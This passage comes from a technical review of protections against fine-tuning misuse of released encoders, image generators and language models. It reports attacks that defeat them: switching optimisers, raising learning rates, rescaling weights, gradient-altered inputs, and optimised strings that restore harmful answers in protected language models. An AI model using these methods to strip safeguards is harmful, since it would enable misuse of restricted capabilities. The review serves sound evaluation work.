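LEACE makes this difference zero. If the base rates differ, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and linear heads can no longer predict $y$ either. So if a linear head for surgeons still works after LEACE, the average embeddings of men and women must differ among surgeons, among non-surgeons, or both. A linear head trained only on a class where they differ can then recover some information about gender. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, this kind of leakage remained with all four encoders.

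Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each authorised class instead. It allows users to learn whatever the authorised answer reveals about the prohibited one, and removes only what linear heads could learn beyond that. On chest X-rays, the authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung and the prohibited task was to detect a chest tube, a common treatment for it. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear heads had lost under LEACE, and leakage among X-rays with the same diagnosis was about the same as with LEACE. Whether TC-LEACE is acceptable depends on why the developer wants to hide the tube.

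### Prohibited inputs of another kind

The bound applies because every biography has both a profession and a gender. A photograph of a dog has a breed but no type of tank, and a photograph of a tank has a type but no breed. An encoder could in principle recognise the tanks and give them all the same embedding $v$:

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } x \text{ shows a military vehicle}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

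If the encoder gave all military vehicles the same embedding, every head would give them all the same answer, so it could do no better than always naming the most common type. Dogs, cats and delivery vans would keep their old embeddings, and nothing else would get worse. The same approach fails for biographies, because giving every woman's biography the same embedding would reveal her gender and hide her profession.

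How close an encoder can get to this ideal depends partly on how much the domains overlap. Suppose it blocks a share $b$ of authorised pictures by mistake and misses a share $m$ of prohibited ones. Then

$$b+m\ge 1-d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of pictures. If no picture could come from both domains, $d$ is 1 and perfect recognition is possible. If $d$ is 0.9, perhaps because some pictures show a dog sitting on a tank, the two kinds of mistake sum to at least 10%.

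Overlap of this sort probably explains little of the damage in the experiments, because a classifier can usually tell two image datasets apart easily, even when they show similar digits, like the two that gave EncoderLock the most trouble. Shared features are a more likely cause, since EncoderLock changes weights that many domains use, rather than adding a recogniser. No theorem rules out a method that does less damage.

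A recogniser would also make mistakes, especially on pictures unlike those it was trained on. If it misses 20% of the tanks, and a head classifies 80% of these correctly, the head's overall accuracy on ten equally common types of tank is about 24%, compared with 10% for guessing. All the blocked pictures have the same embedding, so the user can identify them and crop or recolour them until they pass. The recogniser may also block armoured cash vans, or other permitted pictures that the developer didn't think to test.

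If users can reach the encoder only through an interface, the developer can put a separate classifier in front of it to refuse pictures of tanks, without changing the encoder. If the weights are released, users can delete that classifier. The developer would have to build the recognition of tanks into the encoder, so that removing it also destroys the features that make the encoder useful for pictures of tanks. Those are largely the same features the encoder needs for pictures of delivery vans.

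## Tests against users who depart from the developer's assumptions

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods, often against users much like those they had simulated in training. Two evaluations cover a wider range of users. Hong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on five methods and grouped the attacks by the data the user has. Li and colleagues started with the user each method was built to resist, then varied the data, the training settings and the starting weights one at a time.

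### Fifteen attacks on five methods

Hong and colleagues call their benchmark NTLBench. It covers NTL, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, SOPHON and H-NTL, which trains a network to classify authorised pictures by content and prohibited ones by style. They trained every method on the same small image network, VGG-13, for up to 50 epochs. For each method they tried five values of its settings and kept the one with the best score at release:

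$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(acc^{A}+100-acc^{P}\big)$$

where $acc^A$ and $acc^P$ are the percentage accuracies on the authorised and prohibited domains. This favours settings that look good before anyone attacks the network.

All the attacks used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The user had 10% of the training images and trained for up to 50 epochs. The table shows accuracies in percent, and the last three columns give accuracy on the prohibited domain after the most successful attack in each group.

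| Method | Authorised, at release | Prohibited, at release | User has authorised pictures only | User has unlabelled prohibited pictures | User has labelled prohibited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 | 9.9 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 | 10.7 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 | 9.9 | 63.7 | 42.1 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 | 24.8 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 | 11.3 | 60.6 | 43.6 | 58.4 |
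| No protection | 88.2 | 65.7 | – | – | – |

No method withstood all three groups. Ordinary fine-tuning on authorised pictures alone barely raised accuracy on the prohibited domain for NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, which agrees with the earlier watermark tests. But an attack called TransNTL, which also uses no prohibited pictures, raised that accuracy to within six percentage points of the unprotected network's for four of the five methods. TransNTL exploits a side effect of the protection. Networks protected by NTL or CUTI-domain also do badly on slightly altered authorised pictures, and training them to handle those pictures restores much of their accuracy on the prohibited domain too. As a defence, the TransNTL paper proposes repairing this weakness before release.

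The attacks with unlabelled pictures come from research on adapting networks to new conditions. They typically replace labels with the network's own predictions or the similarity between pictures. Their success varied a lot. Against CUTI-domain, one of the six attacks reached 63.8% accuracy and two did no better than random guessing.

CUTI-domain probably does not hold against users with labelled pictures, even though the attack using labels reached only 15.9%. Such users could ignore their labels and run the attack that reached 63.8% without any, so the 15.9% reflects a weak attack. Fine-tuning the whole CUTI-domain network also cut its accuracy on the authorised domain to 13.3% or less, so the training may have wrecked the network. In the pruning experiments, too, users recovered much more from a CUTI-domain network when they lowered the learning rate.

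SOPHON did worst against labelled pictures, although it is the only one of the five methods designed to resist them. In its inventors' tests, fine-tuning the whole network gave an accuracy of only 15.2%, compared with 72.9% here. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs extremely many training epochs and may still fail against unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning. The benchmark cannot separate these two causes, but accuracy on the prohibited domain was 24.8% at release, which suggests that the protection had not finished training. The two domains here are also very similar, with nine classes in common, which makes it harder to block one and keep the other.

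Hong and colleagues do not report how well a network trained from scratch, or the unprotected network after fine-tuning, would do on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much of SOPHON's 72.9% comes from the released weights.

### Harder datasets

On datasets with more classes, the methods worked poorly even before an attack. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, including clip art and photographs. An unprotected network scored 66.4% on the authorised style and 36.9% on the prohibited one. NTL kept authorised accuracy at 64.8% but lowered prohibited accuracy only to 32.4%. CUPI-domain lowered prohibited accuracy to 2.3%, but authorised accuracy fell to 11.6%. CUTI-domain and H-NTL both lowered prohibited accuracy to about 17%, with authorised accuracy at 57% and 51% respectively.

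On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the unprotected network reached only 9.9% accuracy on the prohibited style, so there was little accuracy to remove. Even so, accuracy on the authorised domain fell from 45.6% to 33.3% under H-NTL, 14.0% under CUTI-domain, 7.6% under NTL and 0.8% under CUPI-domain. Many of the published results come from digit datasets with ten classes, where all five methods lost less than three percentage points of authorised accuracy. Harder datasets such as DomainNet are closer to how people would use an encoder.

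### Linear heads on protected encoders

Li and colleagues tested four methods. IMMA and its extension MIMA, which covers several artists at once, protect image generators. CLAMP protects both generators and classifiers. CondNum protects encoders by slowing the training of linear heads on them.

CondNum makes a good head for the prohibited task slower to find by raising the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature of the loss. It does this by concentrating the embeddings in a few directions. Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so if the ratio is 100, a typical safe step closes only about 1% of the remaining distance in the shallowest direction. CondNum is not designed to remove the information that the head needs.

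The user in these tests froze a ResNet-18 encoder and trained a linear head for 50 epochs. The four prohibited tasks were Stanford Cars and VMMRdb-196 (196 types of car each), Food-101 (101 dishes) and Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower). The table gives percentage accuracies for CondNum, averaged over five points in training, first with plain gradient descent, which the method assumes, and then with Adam.

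| Prohibited task | Plain, unprotected | Plain, protected | Adam, unprotected | Adam, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3 | 22.7 | 35.6 | 30.4 |
| Food-101 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 48.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 15.6 |

Even against the user the developer expected, the protection lowered performance by at most about six percentage points. On all four tasks, adapting the protected encoder with Adam gave better results than adapting the unprotected one with plain gradient descent. Switching to Adam takes almost no effort, and its separate step size for each weight partly compensates for uneven curvature.

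Some of the protection also wore off within the 50 epochs. On Flowers-102, the protected encoder scored lower than the unprotected one on average over the five points, but by the last epoch it had reached 78.7%, slightly above the unprotected encoder's 78.1%.

### Changed pictures

Li and colleagues also let the user alter the training pictures by amounts far too small to see, at most one brightness level in 255 for CondNum and two for CLAMP. The user chose the changes using the encoder's gradients, so that the embeddings would spread over more directions and the head would learn more from them. Computing the gradients requires the encoder's weights, so a user who can reach the encoder only through an interface could not choose the changes in the same way.

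The next table shows how CondNum performed under each change. Each figure is the relative drop in accuracy, in percent, from an unprotected encoder to the protected one for the same user. A negative figure means the protected encoder was more useful for the prohibited task.

| Prohibited task | Expected user | User with Adam | User with altered pictures | Developer with synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
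| Stanford Cars | 21.0 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Food-101 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | – |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 6.5 |

A control test with random noise of the same strength added to the pictures left the CondNum encoder's accuracy almost unchanged on Food-101 and Flowers-102, so the direction of the changes mattered and not just their size.

They also measured how many directions the embeddings effectively use. If $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the embeddings in direction $i$, the participation ratio is

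$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 2 when two directions are equally strong, but only 1.02 when one is a hundred times weaker than the other. On Flowers-102, CondNum lowered the ratio from 2.26 to 1.39, and the altered pictures raised it back to 2.11. On VMMRdb-196, the altered pictures reversed only about half of the drop, and most of the protection also survived there. Both results fit the explanation that CondNum protects by squeezing the embeddings into fewer directions.

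In the table's last column, the user trains as expected, but the developer has no real pictures from the prohibited domain and generates synthetic ones from the class names. At the end of training, heads on encoders protected this way were slightly more accurate than heads on unprotected ones in all three tests. Accuracy on Stanford Cars was 33.0% with or without this protection, compared with 28.1% when the developer had used real pictures. Zero-shot EncoderLock did much better with synthetic pictures of military vehicles, but it changes the encoder in a different way, and its inventors ran that test.

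CLAMP's protection also weakened. With the altered pictures, its relative drop fell from 38.1% to 17.0% on Stanford Cars and from 20.6% to 4.8% on Flowers-102. A learning rate ten times higher alone reduced these drops to 23.2% and 6.9%. The expected user in the CLAMP tests also seems to have trained poorly. On Flowers-102, that user's head reached only 42.7% on an unprotected ResNet-18, whereas the head in the CondNum tests reached 75.2%. The starting encoders may have differed too, but testing a protection against a poorly trained head can easily make it look stronger than it is.

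### Image generators

For the generators, the prohibited capability was imitating one of five artists. The user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 20 pictures in the artist's style. Li and colleagues measured the percentage by which similarity to reference pictures fell, a metric Zheng and Yeh introduced in *IMMA* (2023). These percentages can't be compared with the accuracy drops above, because even a failed imitation scores as fairly similar to the reference. The table averages the reported figures over the five artists.

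| What the user changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Took pictures from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Described the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Altered the pictures using the model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Made all three changes to the data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Raised the learning rate tenfold | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rescaled the starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

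MIMA reduced the model's measured ability to imitate the artists by 20.8% when the user trained it as expected. With the higher learning rate, the protected model scored 5.3% better at imitating them than the unprotected one.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change any picture that the released model produces, but it can affect training. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$. Setting both to 1 gives the same output as setting $u$ to 10 and $v$ to 0.1. But adding 0.1 to $v$ changes the product by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second. If a protection depends on how the model responds to small weight updates, the user can alter that response by rescaling the weights before training begins.

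CLAMP also protects language models, and there the user's changes had an even larger effect. When the user trained on harmful requests as expected, the three protected models gave harmful answers to at most 4.8% of new requests. When the user first added an optimised string of text to each training request, the share of harmful answers rose to at least 59.8%.

### Overfitting to the simulated user

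Li and colleagues conclude that the methods overfit to the user that the developer simulates. In the notation used earlier, the developer wants a high prohibited loss under every procedure in $\mathcal{A}$ but can only train against a small subset $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$. For any encoder,

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}L_P\big(a(\phi)\big)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\hat{\mathcal{A}}}L_P\big(a(\phi)\big)$$

Training makes the encoder harder for the simulated user to adapt to a prohibited domain, but may not make it harder for a user who chooses a different method. Suppose a developer has two encoders to choose from. With the first, the simulated user reaches 20% accuracy on the prohibited domain and a user with another optimiser reaches 70%. With the second, the simulated user reaches 40% and the other user 45%. A developer who tests only with the simulated user will release the first encoder, although the second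 protects better against a user who can choose their optimiser.

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from Li and colleagues' measurements of how strongly IMMA changed the model's response to different words. IMMA amplified the response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, and to other artists' names by only 11 to 15. The protection depended largely on the name, so a user could avoid much of it by describing the style instead.

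However, overfitting doesn't explain everything. If the higher learning rate worked only because the developer had not expected it, training against it should restore the protection. Li and colleagues tried this with a rate three times the usual one. Averaged over the five artists, similarity fell by 6.0% for IMMA and 14.7% for CLAMP, less than when the developer had trained against the usual rate (6.8% and 20.6%). So a user with a higher learning rate seems to be harder to stop, whether or not the developer expects one. The same may be true of Adam and CondNum. More varied training can help with overfitting, but a method that cannot stop a stronger user may need a different design.

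The learning rate matters for language models too. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested TAR. After a user trained the model for 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it answered only 30.7% of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. At five times that rate, accuracy reached 60.9% after about 126 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that TAR's resistance varied when users trained at learning rates outside the range used in TAR's training.

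Even smaller changes can reverse a result. Zloczower and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues re-examined two language-model defences, TAR and RepNoise. Repeating the attacks with new random seeds, a different training program or a different prompt format overturned conclusions from the original tests.

### What defenders can say in reply

One reply is that a protection need not be unbreakable. Zheng and Yeh aim to make harmful adaptation more difficult, and Henderson and colleagues made the same argument for task blocking. Rosati and colleagues say that slowing down training may prevent accidental misuse, as when a company fine-tunes a model on data that happens to contain harmful examples. But they also prove that, for a broad class of methods that slow training, including their own, a motivated attacker who knows enough about the protection can make training fast again by enlarging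 the model. The extra size grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

In these tests, a user deliberately trying to get around the restriction often needed to change only one setting, without enlarging the model. Finding the right setting may take several attempts, but training a linear head on stored embeddings takes so little compute that a user can try dozens.

Some protection did carry over to users who departed from the developer's assumptions. Zheng and Yeh found that IMMA worked against three ways of fine-tuning an image generator, although the simulated user took only one gradient step at a time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that IMMA's protection carries over between two of these methods. In their own tests, CLAMP still lowered similarity by 23.8% for one artist at the highest learning rate, and CondNum kept most of its effect on VMMRdb-196 when the user altered the pictures.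 A developer would struggle to rely on this protection because how much survived varied so much between artists and datasets.

A developer could also train against more varied users, which helped TAR. Li and colleagues tried something similar by training IMMA on five descriptions instead of one. Users who described the style without the artist's name still cut the average fall in similarity from 18.8% to 8.8%. But all five descriptions contained the name, so this was a weak test. Including descriptions without names might work better.

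Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, change the objective because they argue that a high condition number is not enough to slow training. For example, the loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$ has a condition number of 100. One step of gradient descent from $x=y=1$, with a learning rate of 0.01, sets $x$ to 0 and $y$ to 0.99, and the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.49. Progress along $y$ is slow, but $y$ contributed only 0.5 of the initial 50.5. They therefore also train the model to have small gradients on the harmful loss, which puts the user's training on a plateau.

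They assume a user who controls the training settings, and they report that language models protected in this way resisted varied fine-tuning, but their theorem covers only plain gradient descent with a limited learning rate. Rosati and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the loss can work, because a flatter loss lets the user take larger steps. SOPHON's failure against long training with Adam supports this doubt.

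### EncoderLock has no independent test

Only Ding and colleagues, who developed EncoderLock, appear to have published tests of it. Their evidence for its robustness comes from varying the design of the head and the amount of prohibited data. Hong and colleagues do not include EncoderLock in NTLBench, and Li and colleagues cite it without testing it.

The results for CondNum are the closest available comparison, because they also concern new heads on a frozen encoder. A different optimiser recovered much of the accuracy that the expected user had lost with CondNum. This strengthens the concern that the 16 heads in EncoderLock's own test may have trained badly. It would be easy to try a different optimiser on EncoderLock too. The comparison is limited because EncoderLock trains against a new head in every round and lowered accuracy far more than CondNum did.

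### What a sound test would vary and report

If the encoder is behind an interface, an outside tester could begin with changes that need only the embeddings: rescaling them, trying several optimisers and learning rates, classifying each picture by its nearest neighbours, and collecting the training pictures from another source. If the weights are released, the tester would also fine-tune the encoder, change the starting weights, and alter pictures using the encoder's gradients.

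Li and colleagues recommend first varying each choice separately, to show what the protection depends on, and then combining them, because a real user can make several changes at once. The combination is not always the strongest attack. When they combined all three changes to the data for the image generators, the user got the best result, or tied for the best, in eight of ten cases. A single change worked better in the other two.

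NTLBench shows why a test should also account for what data the user holds. A user with labels can do anything a user without them can, so the reported accuracy should never be lower for the user with labels. The same holds for training time, and most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues repeat the advice, from research on deliberately misleading inputs, to plot the attacker's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps brings no further gain.

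For each change, the tester should also repeat the test with the unprotected encoder, keeping the user and settings the same, and with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Reports should give accuracies as well as relative drops, because a relative drop can shrink when the unprotected encoder gets worse. If a user optimises a change, such as an alteration to the pictures, testing a random change of the same size shows whether the optimisation mattered. Users can keep their best attempt, so reports should give the best run as well as the average.

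When accuracy stays low, the tester should check that the user's training worked. Running the same training on an unprotected encoder first would help, as would adjusting it on the protected encoder until no further change improves the result.

Some of the attacks should stay unknown to the developer until the protection is finished, just as researchers keep test images out of a classifier's training set. Otherwise the developer can tune the protection to those attacks. Ideally, people other than the developer would design them.

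Finally, tests should vary the permitted uses as much as the prohibited ones. Li and colleagues list permitted adaptation among the requirements for a good protection, but their experiments focus on harmful adaptation. Training against many kinds of prohibited user may make the encoder harder to adapt to any domain, and a test with only one permitted task and one set of training settings could easily miss this.
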